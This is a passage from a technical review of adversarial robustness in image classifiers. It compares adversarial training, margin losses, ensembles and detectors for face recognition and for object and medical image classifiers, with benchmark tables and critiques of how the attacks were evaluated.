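| PGD training, CosFace | 86.2% | 9.83 | 10.02 | 1.96 | 2.16 |
| PGD training, ArcFace | 87.7% | 9.89 | 11.42 | 1.86 | 2.35 |

Adversarial training raises the change needed for dodging under BIM about sixfold, from about 1.7 levels to about 10. No loss or architecture in the undefended tests came close to that. The protection holds even though the training attack targets class labels and the test attack targets the distance between two photographs of people not seen in training.

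JPEG compression appears to help against BIM but not against the Carlini-Wagner attack, where its figures fall within the range of the undefended IResNet50 networks. Random resizing and padding does better, but an attacker who averaged the gradient over many random draws would probably need a smaller change, so its figures are best read as upper limits on the change needed.

The margin losses do not help much here. All four lower clean accuracy by 2.4 to 6.3 percentage points compared with plain PGD training, although margins usually raise accuracy in ordinary training. All four also make dodging slightly easier. SphereFace and ArcFace make impersonation harder under BIM, but a stricter threshold would produce the same pattern, and the benchmark does not list thresholds for the defended models. The AM-Softmax and CosFace rows use the same loss formula but differ by 0.6 levels for impersonation,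 so differences smaller than that mean little.

The gain is smaller when the attacker has an $\ell_2$ budget. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the $\ell_\infty$ attack used in training, and the first-order estimate from the theory gives an idea of the mechanism. If $g$ is the gradient of the distance and $n$ the number of pixel values, the ratio of the two minimum perturbations should be

$$\frac{\epsilon^*_\infty}{\epsilon^*_2} \approx \frac{\sqrt{n}\,\lVert g\rVert_2}{\lVert g\rVert_1}$$

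This ratio is 1 if every pixel value matters equally and grows as the sensitivity concentrates on fewer of them. For BIM dodging, it is about 2.0 for the undefended softmax network (1.66 against 0.84) and about 4.4 after PGD training (10.34 against 2.37). The trained network therefore seems to rely on fewer pixels, and an attacker who may change those pixels a lot regains part of the advantage that training removed. The estimate is rough for changes of this size.

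### The price in accuracy

Almost all of the drop in LFW accuracy comes from the adversarial training rather than from the defended networks' training set, which was smaller than that of most of the undefended ones. In *Adversarial Learning with Margin-based Triplet Embedding Regularization*, Zhong and Deng (2019) trained an undefended ArcFace network on the same CASIA-WebFace photographs and got 99.5%. A fall from 99.5% to 91.3% means about 520 mistakes on the 6,000 pairs instead of about 30.

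In *Metric Learning for Adversarial Robustness*, the clean accuracy of object classifiers fell with PGD training from 95.0% to 87.1% on CIFAR-10 and from 60.6% to 44.8% on Tiny ImageNet, a set of small pictures in 200 classes.

Accuracy losses in percentage points are hard to compare across these tasks because chance accuracy is 50% on LFW but 10% on CIFAR-10. With PGD training, the face model lost about 17% of its above-chance accuracy, the CIFAR-10 classifier 9% and the Tiny ImageNet classifier 26%. By this measure, the loss for face recognition is in the ordinary range. However, these classifiers date from 2019, and face recognition would compare less well if newer robust classifiers lose less accuracy.

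Accuracy on balanced pairs also makes the face model look better than it would in practice. If its mistakes split evenly between same-person and different-person pairs, it accepts nearly 9% of strangers. An operator who needed one false accept in a million would have to tighten the threshold drastically and would turn away many genuine users, though the benchmark does not report how many.

The resulting robustness is similar too. In *Boosting Adversarial Training with Hypersphere Embedding*, Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020) found that a PGD-trained CIFAR-10 classifier classified 54% of images correctly under a 20-step PGD attack at about 8 levels, so its median minimum perturbation must be a little above 8. The face model's median is about 10 under 20 steps of BIM. The attacks and success criteria differ, so I would not put weight on the remaining gap.

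### Adding the face recipe to an object classifier

Pang and Xiao Yang, who also led the face benchmark, share first authorship of the CIFAR-10 study, which tests whether techniques from face recognition losses make an object classifier more robust. They added the three operations of the CosFace loss to adversarial training: normalising the features, normalising the class weights and applying a margin of 0.2, with a scale of 15.

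Their case for normalising the features starts from the lead of the correct class $y$ over a rival $j$. Without a bias term, it is

$$z_y - z_j = \lVert W_y - W_j\rVert\,\lVert f(x)\rVert\,\cos\theta$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the feature vector and the difference of the two weight vectors. Both lengths are positive, so the answer flips only when $\cos\theta$ changes sign. But the gradient that an ordinary attack follows contains two parts:

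$$\nabla_x(z_y - z_j) = \lVert W_y - W_j\rVert\,\Big(\cos\theta\,\nabla_x\lVert f(x)\rVert + \lVert f(x)\rVert\,\nabla_x\cos\theta\Big)$$

The first part, the length part, shortens the feature vector, which lowers the network's confidence but can never change its answer. It hinders an $\ell_\infty$ attack even more, because the attack uses only the sign of the gradient at each pixel value. Wherever the length part outweighs an angle part of opposite sign, the attack moves that value a full step in the wrong direction for turning the vector. Normalising the features removes the length part, so every step goes towards turning it.

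Pang and colleagues checked this on a normally trained CIFAR-10 network. A single PGD step reduced its accuracy to 67.1%, and to 62.9% when the attack's loss used normalised features. After two steps the figures were 50.4% and 33.8%. Better attacks should make better training examples, and training with three PGD steps per image and the new loss did produce a network more robust to PGD than training with seven steps without it. An attack on an ordinary face model already has this advantage, since the embeddings it compares have length one.

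Normalisation should also change which images the network learns from. In ordinary training, the network can keep lowering its loss on easy images by lengthening their feature vectors, so it learns less from the hard ones, which in adversarial training are mostly the altered images. With normalised features and weights, the score depends on a cosine, which cannot exceed 1, and this limits how far the network can lower its loss on easy images. Normalising the class weights also corrects an imbalance between classes. An untargeted attack usually makes the network label a dog picture "cat" and seldom "plane", so some classes receive far more adversarial examples than others, which would make their weight vectors differ in length without normalisation.

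The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 for the same wide residual network, trained at a budget of 8 levels. The feature attack targets the network's internal features instead of its class scores, and FAB is the minimum-perturbation attack in AutoAttack.

| Training | Clean | PGD, 20 steps | PGD, 500 steps | Feature attack | FAB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 86.75 | 53.97 | 51.63 | 52.38 | 51.23 |
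| with face operations | 86.19 | 59.36 | 57.59 | 52.88 | 54.45 |
| TRADES | 84.62 | 56.48 | 54.84 | 55.09 | 53.58 |
| with face operations | 84.88 | 62.02 | 60.75 | 58.13 | 53.50 |

The gain is more than five points under the PGD attack, but it nearly disappears under the feature attack for PGD training and under FAB for TRADES. The fairest comparison uses the lowest figure in each row. By that measure, PGD training gains 1.65 points (51.23 to 52.88), TRADES loses 0.08, and adversarial logit pairing, a third training method in the study, loses 0.9.

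The likely cause is the loss used in the PGD test. As written, this attack applies softmax to cosines without the scale of 15. Cosines lie between −1 and 1, so no wrong class can get more than about 7.4 times the weight of another in the gradient, and the attack is spread over all nine wrong classes when it should concentrate on the nearest. Pang and colleagues also ran PGD with the full training loss, including the scale and margin. The accuracy of the PGD-trained network with face operations then fell from 59.36% to 55.25% with 20 steps and from 57.59% to 52.54% with 500, which leaves a gain of about one point.

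In the ablation with PGD training, normalising features alone gave 54.5% accuracy under 20-step PGD, normalising weights alone gave 53.9%, and doing both gave 59.0%. Adding the margin, the part most specific to face recognition, raised this by only 0.4 points, though it added about two points with TRADES training. These figures all come from 20-step PGD, which overstates the gain.

### The AutoAttack scores

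Pang and colleagues reported an AutoAttack accuracy of 53.16% for their PGD-trained network with face operations, and 53.74% for a deeper one. That was a leading result at the time for training without extra data. They did not test the same network without the face operations.

Fakorede, Nirala and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness with Hypersphere Embedding and Angular-Based Regularizations*, supplied the missing comparison.

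| Dataset and training | Without face operations | With face operations |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, PGD training | 51.80 | 51.65 |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES | 53.06 | 52.11 |
| CIFAR-100, PGD training | 23.89 | 23.55 |
| CIFAR-100, TRADES | 24.65 | 24.10 |

The gain disappears in all four rows. The losses are under a point, smaller than the 1.5-point gap between the two groups' scores for nominally the same CIFAR-10 method, so the results are evidence of no benefit and only weak evidence of harm. They also undermine an ImageNet result, in which the face operations raised a ResNet-50's accuracy under 50-step PGD from 31.4% to 39.9%. Pang and colleagues report only PGD for that comparison, and PGD gave misleading results on CIFAR-10.

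Fakorede and colleagues later replaced the margin with two penalties. One is the squared angle between an altered image's features and the correct class's weight vector, and the other discourages class weight vectors from lying close together. With both penalties, accuracy under AutoAttack reached 52.69% on CIFAR-10, above PGD training but still slightly below plain TRADES. On CIFAR-100 it reached 25.32%, the highest of the five methods.

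Their ablation is another example of PGD giving a misleading result. Adding the first penalty alone raised AutoAttack accuracy from 51.0% to 53.1% but lowered accuracy under 500-step PGD from 62.3% to 61.5%. A researcher who tested only with PGD would have discarded this penalty, although it is the more useful of the two.

### The loss without adversarial training

Pang and colleagues tested their operations only together with adversarial training, so their results don't isolate the effect of a face recognition loss on an object classifier. In a small experiment that does, Zhong and Deng trained ResNet-18 models on handwritten digits with softmax or ArcFace loss, each with and without adversarial training. They attacked all four models with a very large perturbation budget of 76 levels.

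| Training | Clean | FGSM | BIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 99.6% | 10.4% | 0.0% |
| ArcFace | 99.5% | 28.6% | 1.7% |
| Softmax, adversarial training | 99.6% | 99.9% | 3.1% |
| ArcFace, adversarial training | 99.5% | 99.5% | 30.5% |

ArcFace alone nearly triples accuracy under the weak attack but leaves it close to zero under the strong one. This agrees with the results for undefended face networks, where margins did not substantially improve robustness. Combined with adversarial training, ArcFace appears to add 27 points under BIM. However, this adversarial training was a weak form that used single-step FGSM examples, and the softmax network classified attacked digits more accurately than clean ones, a sign that it had learned to recognise traces of that attack. ArcFace had no comparable advantage in the face benchmark, which used multi-step training.

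### Triplet terms

*Metric Learning for Adversarial Robustness* adds a triplet loss term to a classifier's adversarial training. The anchor is the altered image, the match is a clean image of the same class, and the non-match is the nearest clean image of another class in the current batch. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under PGD with 20 restarts rose from 45.2% to 50.0%, while clean accuracy fell by about one point.

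Most of this benefit depends on how the non-match is chosen. With a random image of another class, accuracy was 49.9% under a single PGD run but 45.6% with 20 restarts, so the apparent gain arose mostly because the single run missed successful attacks. The benefit is also smaller on harder data. On Tiny ImageNet, the triplet term raised accuracy under Carlini-Wagner, the strongest attack there, from 17.34% to 17.48%. The study predates AutoAttack, and given what happened to the normalised losses, I would want that test before trusting the five-point gain on CIFAR-10.

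Zhong and Deng designed a triplet term for face models. It takes a source photograph $s$ and a target photograph $t$ of someone else, and first computes a small change $\delta$ that moves the source's embedding towards the target's. It then adds the penalty

$$\max\big(0,\ m + D(s+\delta,\, s) - D(s+\delta,\, t)\big)$$

to the ArcFace loss. The penalty is zero once the altered photograph is closer to its own original than to the target by the margin $m$. Because it works on embeddings, it avoids the mismatch between a training attack on classes and a test attack on distances.

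They fine-tuned pretrained ArcFace networks with this term, usually for no more than three passes through the data. For comparison, they fine-tuned the same networks on adversarial examples without the triplet penalty. They then altered each of the 13,233 LFW photographs to impersonate each of five people, with the match threshold set to give a false accept rate of 0.001. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded with an iterative attack on the embedding.

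| Training photographs | Budget | ArcFace | With adversarial examples | With triplet term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CASIA-WebFace | 5 | 100% | 5.7% | 3.5% |
| CASIA-WebFace | 10 | 100% | 49.5% | 27.4% |
| VGGFace2 | 5 | 100% | 5.5% | 6.1% |
| VGGFace2 | 10 | 100% | 63.8% | 35.6% |
| MS-Celeb-1M | 5 | 100% | 20.1% | 7.9% |
| MS-Celeb-1M | 10 | 100% | 62.6% | 61.4% |

Adversarial examples account for most of the gain at 5 levels. At 10 levels, the triplet term adds a good deal on two of the three training sets and almost nothing on the third, which has by far the most identities. Fine-tuning the MS-Celeb-1M network on VGGFace2 instead lowered the figure to 19.5%.

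LFW accuracy stayed between 99.4% and 99.8%, while the networks in the face benchmark lost eight points or more for a similar resistance to impersonation. Fine-tuning a good network may reduce accuracy less than training it only on altered images throughout. Zhong and Deng's tests were also easier. They did not test dodging, and their false accept rate of 0.001 probably sets a stricter threshold than the benchmark's, which makes impersonation harder. The attack took only about 12 steps at 10 levels, and it was the same one used in training.

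Their digit experiment gives another reason for caution. With the triplet term, the softmax network scored 96.8% under single-step FGSM and 98.7% under BIM. BIM takes about 80 steps, so it should not do worse than a single step with the same budget. When it does, the gradients have usually become unreliable for finding adversarial examples, and a different attack might do much better. The face results do not show this sign, since the iterative attack beat the single-step one there.

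### Metric learning and ensembles

Outside face recognition, Panum and colleagues applied their training method to networks that retrieve pictures of birds, cars and products. They measured how often the nearest stored picture belonged to the same class as the query. For ordinarily trained networks, PGD attacks cut this share from at least 59.1% to at most 4.0%. On the product pictures, robust training kept it at 53.6% under attack, compared with 71.8% for an ordinary network that was not attacked, and left results on clean pictures largely unchanged. The attack budget was 0.01, which is about 2.6 of 255 levels if pixel values run from 0 to 1, and much milder than the 8 levels usual for classifiers.

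Ke found that classifier defences such as PGD training and TRADES performed poorly when adapted to networks that group unlabelled pictures. Ke instead split the training data into parts and trained an ensemble of networks, each on all but one part, adding adversarial training so that a single altered picture would be less likely to fool every network. Ke reports that the ensemble was much more robust than the adapted defences, with a negligible loss of performance on unaltered pictures, but tested its robustness only against PGD attacks.

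Ensembles also provide the clearest case of a classifier defence that fails on face models for an identifiable reason. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness on Face Recognition Systems*, Amada, Kakizaki and colleagues (2020) tested a method that had worked for object classifiers. The method trains several networks together and rewards them for distributing probability differently over the wrong classes, so that an attack has trouble pushing them all to the same wrong answer. They trained three small ArcFace networks this way and averaged their embeddings, but the ensemble was no more robust than a single network. Rewarding diversity in the embeddings themselves did not help either.

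The class weight vectors explain this. Object classifiers share a fixed list of outputs, so "cat" means the same thing in every network. But each face network learns its own arrangement of identities on the sphere, so two embeddings from different networks can point in different directions while both lie next to the same wrong identity. Differences between the embeddings therefore don't show whether one attack can fool all three networks.

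Amada and colleagues therefore made the networks share one set of class vectors. Sharing the vectors improved robustness even without a diversity reward, and adding a reward for diverse embeddings improved it further. The original reward for diverse wrong-class probabilities still added nothing. LFW accuracy was 99.3% for the single network and 99.4% for the best ensemble.

They used no adversarial training, so the gain comes from the loss and the ensemble design. They tested impersonation on 500 pairs, with three white-box attacks and an ensemble of only three networks. Their graphs show that attacks needed larger changes to succeed, but they report no median to compare with the sixfold gain from adversarial training.

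### The 2025 face recognition challenge

*Adversarial Attack Challenge for Secure Face Recognition 2025* (Tremoço, Medvedev and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition at the International Joint Conference on Biometrics that tested defences on attacks the entrants had not tuned them for. Teams in the resilience track submitted recognition systems meant to keep working under attack, while those in the detection track submitted programs that label a photograph as clean or adversarial. For training, the organisers supplied images altered with ten attack methods, taken from LFW and CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs.

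The organisers computed the adversarial examples on a public ArcFace model and then gave them to the submitted systems, so these were transfer attacks, a much easier test than the white-box attacks above. They made 44,000 dodging and 220,000 impersonation attempts from a private test set of 11,000 same-person pairs and 100,000 different-person pairs. Two of the four test methods were variants of iterated FGSM. SI-FGSM averages gradients over scaled copies of the image, and PI-FGSM, which was also one of the training attacks, works in patches. Of the other two methods, one drew a black grid over the face and the other altered the most significant bits of the pixel values. These two visibly damage the image and don't use gradients, so they are not adversarial examples as this report uses the term.

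The table gives attack success rates in per cent for the three teams in the resilience track, and includes only the better of Gradient Ascent's two entries.

| Attack | Team-Roma | Gradient Ascent | SaeidUCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, dodging | 71.1 | 73.2 | 53.8 |
| Significant bits, dodging | 81.8 | 99.95 | 95.0 |
| PI-FGSM, dodging | 40.6 | 27.6 | 41.2 |
| SI-FGSM, dodging | 14.0 | 20.8 | 41.3 |
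| PI-FGSM, impersonation | 19.8 | 13.9 | 46.8 |
| SI-FGSM, impersonation | 6.1 | 10.9 | 47.1 |

The organisers ranked the systems by $(1-\mathrm{EER})(1-\mathrm{ASR})$, where EER is the error rate under attack at the threshold that makes false accepts and false rejects equally common, and ASR is the attack success rate. Team-Roma won with 0.51, ahead of Gradient Ascent with 0.42 and SaeidUCC with 0.24. Team-Roma applied a Gaussian blur to each photograph, then passed it to a FaceNet model pretrained on CASIA-WebFace. Gradient Ascent used a transformer to restore the image before recognition.

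Tremoço and colleagues credit the blur for much of Team-Roma's result. The winning model also had an error rate of 4.1% on clean pairs, against 12.9% for Gradient Ascent. Its architecture differs from those usually trained with ArcFace, and that difference alone tends to weaken a transferred attack. Nobody ran the model without the blur, so the blur's contribution is unknown.

SaeidUCC was the only team to use PGD training, and it came last. This is poor evidence against adversarial training, because the team's network could barely recognise faces even without an attack. Its error rate on clean pairs was 39.2%, where guessing gives 50%. That low starting accuracy also explains why SI-FGSM dodging raised the error rate only to 39.8%.

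The team BioLab won the detection track with a small convolutional network that learned to tell the ten training attacks apart and then added up their scores. It missed 0.2% of the attacks and wrongly flagged 3.5% of clean photographs. Team-Roma's detector wrongly flagged only 0.4% of clean photographs but missed 8.7% of attacks, largely because it often failed to detect the grid. SaeidUCC's detector labelled every image clean.

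BioLab's error rates are low enough to be useful against attackers who do not know that a detector is present, but the challenge did not include attackers who knew about it. Zhong and Deng point out that an attacker with full access can easily break a detector by computing a change that fools the detector and the face model at once.

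## Specialised and generic classifiers compared on their own tasks

An attacker can fool an undefended face model by changing each pixel value by roughly one to two levels. To judge whether face models are unusually fragile, we need the same figure for undefended object classifiers.

### ImageNet classifiers in pixel levels

Su, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?*, measured 18 ImageNet classifiers, from AlexNet (2012) to NASNet (2017). They drew 1,000 validation images, dropped those that a model got wrong, and picked a random wrong class as the target for each of the rest. They then searched for the smallest $\ell_\infty$ budget at which an iterative form of FGSM, nearly the same as BIM, made the model choose that class. To six of the models they fitted the line

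$$\epsilon^* = \big(2.9\,\ln(1-a) + 6.2\big)\times 10^{-2}$$

where $a$ is the accuracy on clean images and pixel values run from 0 to 1. AlexNet is right on 56.9% of images, so $1-a$ is 0.431 and its natural logarithm is −0.842. This gives

$$\epsilon^* = \big(2.9\times(-0.842) + 6.2\big)\times 10^{-2} = 0.0376, \qquad 0.0376 \times 255 = 9.6 \text{ levels}$$

The same steps give the other rows of the table.

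| Model | Clean accuracy | Change needed, from the line (levels) |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.9% | 9.6 |
| VGG-16 | 71.5% | 6.5 |
| ResNet-152 | 77.8% | 4.7 |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | 80.4% | 3.8 |
| NASNet | 82.7% | 2.8 |

These figures are approximate because they are read from a fitted line. Su and colleagues also say that 0.02 is about 60% of AlexNet's figure, which would put AlexNet closer to 8.5 levels.

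Impersonation is the face recognition attack closest to a targeted attack. In Yang and colleagues' tests, it required perturbations of about 0.8 to 1.4 levels. By these numbers, face models look two to twelve times as fragile as ImageNet classifiers.

Much of that gap probably comes from the attacks' different goals. A random-target attack has to make a randomly chosen class, usually unrelated to the picture, score higher than 999 others. An impersonation attack only has to bring one distance below a threshold, and the thresholds in the face benchmark were loose.

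With an untargeted attack, the order can reverse. *Are Accuracy and Robustness Correlated?* (Rozsa, Günther and Boult, 2016) shows an image of a tiger shark that VGG-16 classifies as a white shark after a change with an $\ell_2$ norm of 15.84 and an $\ell_\infty$ norm of 1. This is equivalent to altering 251 of the image's 150,528 values by one level each. The root mean square change over the whole image is 0.04 levels. ResNet-152, the hardest to fool of the four networks in the example, needed 0.43. The median dodging attack on the softmax face network, measured the same way, needed 0.78. This is only one image, and confusing two sharks is about the easiest mistake an ImageNet model can make, so the example doesn't show that face models are more robust. But whether the attack is targeted clearly matters more than whether the classifier is specialised or generic.

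Input size can't explain the gap in the targeted comparison. The ImageNet models have larger inputs, which should make them easier to fool under the theory's square-root rule. A face model with inputs of the same size might therefore look even more fragile relative to them.

The strength of the attacks is harder to correct for. Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), in *AttackBench*, ran 102 implementations of 20 gradient attacks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet models, with the same cap on queries to the model for each. Different implementations of the same attack gave significantly different results, and the tests turned up five programming errors. Cinà and colleagues therefore take, for each image, the smallest successful change that any of the attacks found, and score each attack against this combined result:

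$$\xi = \frac{\rho\,\epsilon_0 - A}{\rho\,\epsilon_0 - A^*}$$

Here $\rho$ is the clean accuracy, and $\epsilon_0$ is the budget at which the combined attack has fooled the model on every image. $A$ is the area under the curve of accuracy against budget for the attack being scored, and $A^*$ is the same area for the combined attack. An attack that always finds the smallest known change scores 1, and one that finds nothing within $\epsilon_0$ scores 0. Without such scores for both attacks, some of the gap between a face model at 1 level and ResNet-152 at 4.7 could come from a difference between the attacks.

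A matched experiment would not be technically difficult. It would train one architecture twice, once on faces and once on everyday objects, with the same input size, loss, number of classes and number of images per class. Some object classes would be kept out of training, as some people are in open-set face tests, so that both networks could be tested on whether two images show the same person or object class. Both thresholds would be set at the same false accept rate, and the same attacks would be used to find the smallest change that turns a match into a non-match and the smallest that does the reverse. Training each network several times would show how much of any difference is due to chance.

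### Medical classifiers

Ma, Niu and colleagues (2019) concluded in *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems* that attacks succeed more easily on medical classifiers than on classifiers of natural images (everyday photographs). They fine-tuned ResNet-50 networks pretrained on ImageNet for three yes-or-no diagnoses: diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina, a collapsed lung from chest X-rays, and melanoma from close-up photographs of skin. The images were 224 pixels a side, the same size as ImageNet's. The table gives accuracy in per cent under untargeted white-box attacks with a budget of one level.

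| Attack | Retina | Chest X-ray | Skin |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.0 | 94.0 | 87.6 |
| FGSM | 1.2 | 1.9 | 30.0 |
| BIM | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| PGD | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| Carlini-Wagner ($\ell_\infty$ version) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.2 |

For natural images, Ma and colleagues cite earlier ImageNet tests by Kurakin and colleagues, in which targeted attacks often had to change pixels by more than 8 levels. This comparison has the same flaw as the face comparison above, because a two-class network has only one wrong answer, which is easier to reach than one chosen class out of 999.

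The same ImageNet tests allow a fairer comparison because they also included untargeted FGSM. At the smallest budgets, FGSM left Inception v3 with about half of its accuracy. At a budget of one level, it left the retina and X-ray networks with almost none of their accuracy and the skin network with about a third. The architectures differ and FGSM is a weak attack, but these results support Ma and colleagues' conclusion, at least for the retina and X-ray tasks.

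The X-ray result deserves less weight than the retina result. Ma and colleagues report the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a network gives a random diseased image a higher score than a random healthy one. Guessing gives 50%, the X-ray network reached 61%, and the retina network reached 82%. A network can score 61% on this measure and still be 94% accurate if most of the images are healthy and it nearly always answers "no finding". How easily such a network changes its answer is weak evidence about medical diagnosis.

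Adding classes made the X-ray networks easier to attack. FGSM attacks that changed each pixel by at most 0.3 levels cut accuracy to 16.3% with two classes, 10.1% with three and 3.0% with four. Accuracy on clean images also fell, from 94.0% to 84.3%, but by a much smaller proportion. Pixel changes of 0.3 levels work only in the laboratory, because saving the image with whole-number pixel values would round them away.

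Ma and colleagues offer two explanations, the first of which is texture. Gradient maps show that some medical images have much larger regions in which small changes affect the loss than natural images do, perhaps because biological tissue is finely patterned all over. Ma and colleagues call this a partial answer, since some natural images are just as textured.

Ma and colleagues explain the vulnerability of medical image classifiers mainly by arguing that ResNet-50 is too large for the task. Its intermediate features look simpler for medical images than for natural ones, and its loss rises far more steeply around a medical image as the perturbation grows to 8 levels. They attribute the steepness to using an overly complex network on an easy task. But a steep loss is nearly the same thing as the vulnerability it is meant to explain, and it also depends on the scale of the logits, which doesn't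 affect robustness. Training smaller networks on the same images would test the explanation directly, but they argue from the loss surface instead.

Later evidence on network size is mixed. Neethunath, Gladston Raj and Pradeepan (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Learning in Medical Imaging*, cite a study in which simpler medical networks resisted attack better, but lightweight networks did worse in their own benchmark. They ran AutoAttack on five convolutional architectures that classify skin images, and all five were highly vulnerable after ordinary training. With adversarial training, ConvNeXt, a convolutional network that borrows design ideas from transformers, reached a robust accuracy of about 74%, while the lightweight MobileNetV2 and EfficientNet-B2 were exceptionally hard to defend. The paper gives 0% to 7% for lightweight networks in one place and a gap of "over 25%" in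 another, so the lowest figures may belong to networks without adversarial training. In the face benchmark, too, larger networks tended to be harder to fool.

Wasserman (2022), in *Adversarially Robust Medical Classification via Attentive Convolutional Neural Networks*, partly repeated Ma and colleagues' experiment and got very different numbers. The study trained ResNet-50 networks on the same kinds of image and attacked them with PGD. The skin network's accuracy fell to 0% at a budget of 0.01, or 2.6 levels if pixel values run from 0 to 1. The X-ray network still classified 80.5% of images correctly at a budget of 0.32, which on that scale would be 82 levels, enough to ruin the picture.

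I find it hard to believe that a network without any defence withstood this attack. On the same X-rays, a different architecture with an added attention block did worse than guessing once the budget passed 0.00125. The budget here is 256 times larger, so it may really be on a scale from 0 to 255. The ResNet-50 networks with and without the attention block also both ended at 80.5%, as they would if each always gave the more common answer. I would not count this result as evidence against Ma and colleagues, but it shows how much a medical robustness figure can depend on details of the set-up.

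Adversarial attacks on medical images tend to be easier to detect than attacks on natural images. Simple detectors that Ma and colleagues trained on the networks' internal features separated attacked medical images from clean ones with an area under the ROC curve above 98%, while comparable detectors often score below 80% against some attacks on natural images. The attacks were not designed to evade the detectors, though, and Ma and colleagues expect that more careful attacks could.

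### Label sharpness

Konz and Mazurowski (2024), in *The Effect of Intrinsic Dataset Properties on Generalization*, look for the cause in the data instead of the network. In many medical tasks a small abnormality changes the correct answer, so two images can be nearly identical and still have different labels. They measure this with a quantity called label sharpness:

$$\hat K = \max_{j,k}\ \frac{|y_j - y_k|}{\lVert x_j - x_k\rVert_2}$$

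Because the labels $y$ are 0 or 1, label sharpness is one divided by the distance between the two closest images with opposite labels in a balanced sample of 1,000. It was typically about 0.00025 for seven radiology datasets and 0.0001 for four natural-image datasets (ImageNet, CIFAR-10, house numbers and handwritten digits).

Inverting these values gives distances of 4,000 and 10,000. These must be on a pixel scale of 0 to 255, although the paper describes a scale of 0 to 1, on which two colour images of 224 by 224 pixels could be at most 388 apart. On the larger scale, the closest opposite pair differs by about 18 levels per value for a grey X-ray and 26 for a colour photograph. The colour distance is 2.5 times the grey one, but the ratio per value is smaller because a grey image has only a third as many values. Since 18 levels is far more than the one-level change that fooled Ma and colleagues'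 networks, sharp labels alone don't make such fragility unavoidable.

Konz and Mazurowski also give a theoretical argument. If a network's output changes at a rate of at most $K_f$, and the correct class leads by $M$, no change to the image smaller than $M/(\sqrt{2}\,K_f)$ can change the predicted class. They show that $K_f$ approaches the label sharpness as the training set grows, so this guaranteed radius should shrink as labels get sharper. But the two steps use different versions of $K_f$. The guarantee needs a limit that holds for every possible image, while the convergence argument covers only natural images, and a footnote excludes adversarial images from the paper's smoothness assumptions.

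To test the prediction, they trained six networks (three ResNets and three VGGs) on two-class tasks from all eleven datasets, with 500 to 1,750 training images each, and measured how much FGSM raised the loss. The correlation between that rise and label sharpness was positive for every network and budget, ranging from 0.77 for ResNet-18 at a budget of one level to 0.18 for ResNet-34 at a budget of eight. With eleven datasets, a correlation must exceed about 0.60 to be statistically significant at the 5% level, and 8 of the 24 correlations do. The consistent sign suggests a real but loose association, though the evidence comes from FGSM, which is a weak attack.

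Skin images have a label sharpness of about 0.0001, at the upper end of the range for natural-image datasets and below every radiology dataset. In Konz and Mazurowski's tests, the robustness of skin classifiers fell between the two groups for some architectures and close to the natural-image group for others. In Ma and colleagues' experiment, too, the skin network withstood FGSM best.

Neither paper includes faces. Aligned face crops might have sharp labels, because the eyes and mouth are in the same places in every crop and siblings can look very alike. Label sharpness takes less than a second to compute, so this would be easy to check.

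### Different tasks on the same faces

The comparisons so far change both the images and the task. In *Are Facial Attributes Adversarially Robust?*, Rozsa, Günther and colleagues (2016) trained 40 copies of a 16-layer VGG network on the same celebrity photographs, each to judge one attribute, such as whether the person is young or has a big nose. The architecture, loss and input size were also the same, so only the labels differed.

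They then tried to flip each network's answer on 1,000 photographs. One attack was FGSM. The other, the fast flipping attribute method, follows the raw gradient of the network's output $f(x)$:

$$\delta = -w\,\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x}$$

For both, a search found the smallest step that changed the answer. The altered image counted only if its perceptual similarity to the original (the PASS score) was at least 0.95.

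The attacks succeeded on most photographs against the networks for "big nose" and "young", but never against those for "wavy hair" and "wearing necklace". Rozsa and colleagues found this resistance surprising, since no network had resisted adversarial images before without special training. Over all 40 attributes, the flipping method succeeded in 16,021 of 40,000 attempts and FGSM in 10,587.

The design is clean, but the attacks are weak. Both compute the gradient once and then move in a straight line, so a failure shows only that one direction did not work. The difference between the two totals shows that a better direction finds many more adversarial examples. An iterative attack might well have succeeded against the "wavy hair" network too. It is safer to describe some attributes as harder to flip than to call them robust.

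The number of people a face model has to tell apart also affects its robustness. In *Towards Assessing and Characterizing the Semantic Robustness of Face Recognition*, Pérez, Alfarra and colleagues (2022) attacked an ArcFace model and two FaceNets by making small semantic changes to a face's pose, age, gender, smile or eyeglasses. They generated the faces with StyleGAN, a network that turns a list of numbers into a realistic portrait, and ran PGD on that list instead of on the pixels. An attack succeeded if the model matched the altered face to someone else in the gallery. The altered faces are not adversarial examples in this report's sense, because the changes are visible.

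The models correctly identified around 85% of the attacked faces with 5,000 identities in the gallery, and around 70% with a million. The attacked faces and the models' weights stayed the same, so the drop comes entirely from the larger number of wrong identities to choose from. The theory predicts this effect for gallery searches, and it would not occur in a one-to-one check.

The study also shows that measured robustness can depend heavily on the attack used. Against ArcFace with 100,000 identities, PGD fooled the model on 15.1% of 5,000 faces, or about 755. FAB, which searches for the smallest change that fools the model, found an adversarial example for every face, but only 3 of them were within the limits Pérez and colleagues set to preserve identity. If they had used only FAB, ArcFace would have seemed almost perfectly robust to small semantic changes.

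### Accuracy and robustness

Three of these studies disagree about whether more accurate models are easier to fool. Su and colleagues found a trade-off on ImageNet, where halving the error rate lowers robustness by about 5 levels on their fitted line. Two years earlier, Rozsa and colleagues found that more accurate ImageNet networks needed larger changes to be fooled. In the face benchmark, Yang and colleagues found neither a substantial gain in robustness from high accuracy nor a trade-off.

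The choice of models can't explain the disagreement on ImageNet, because both studies tested AlexNet, two VGG networks, GoogLeNet and ResNets of 50, 101 and 152 layers, though Su and colleagues used a later version of the ResNets. Su and colleagues found that AlexNet, the least accurate of these models, was the most robust, whereas in the earlier study fooling a more accurate model generally took a larger change to the image.

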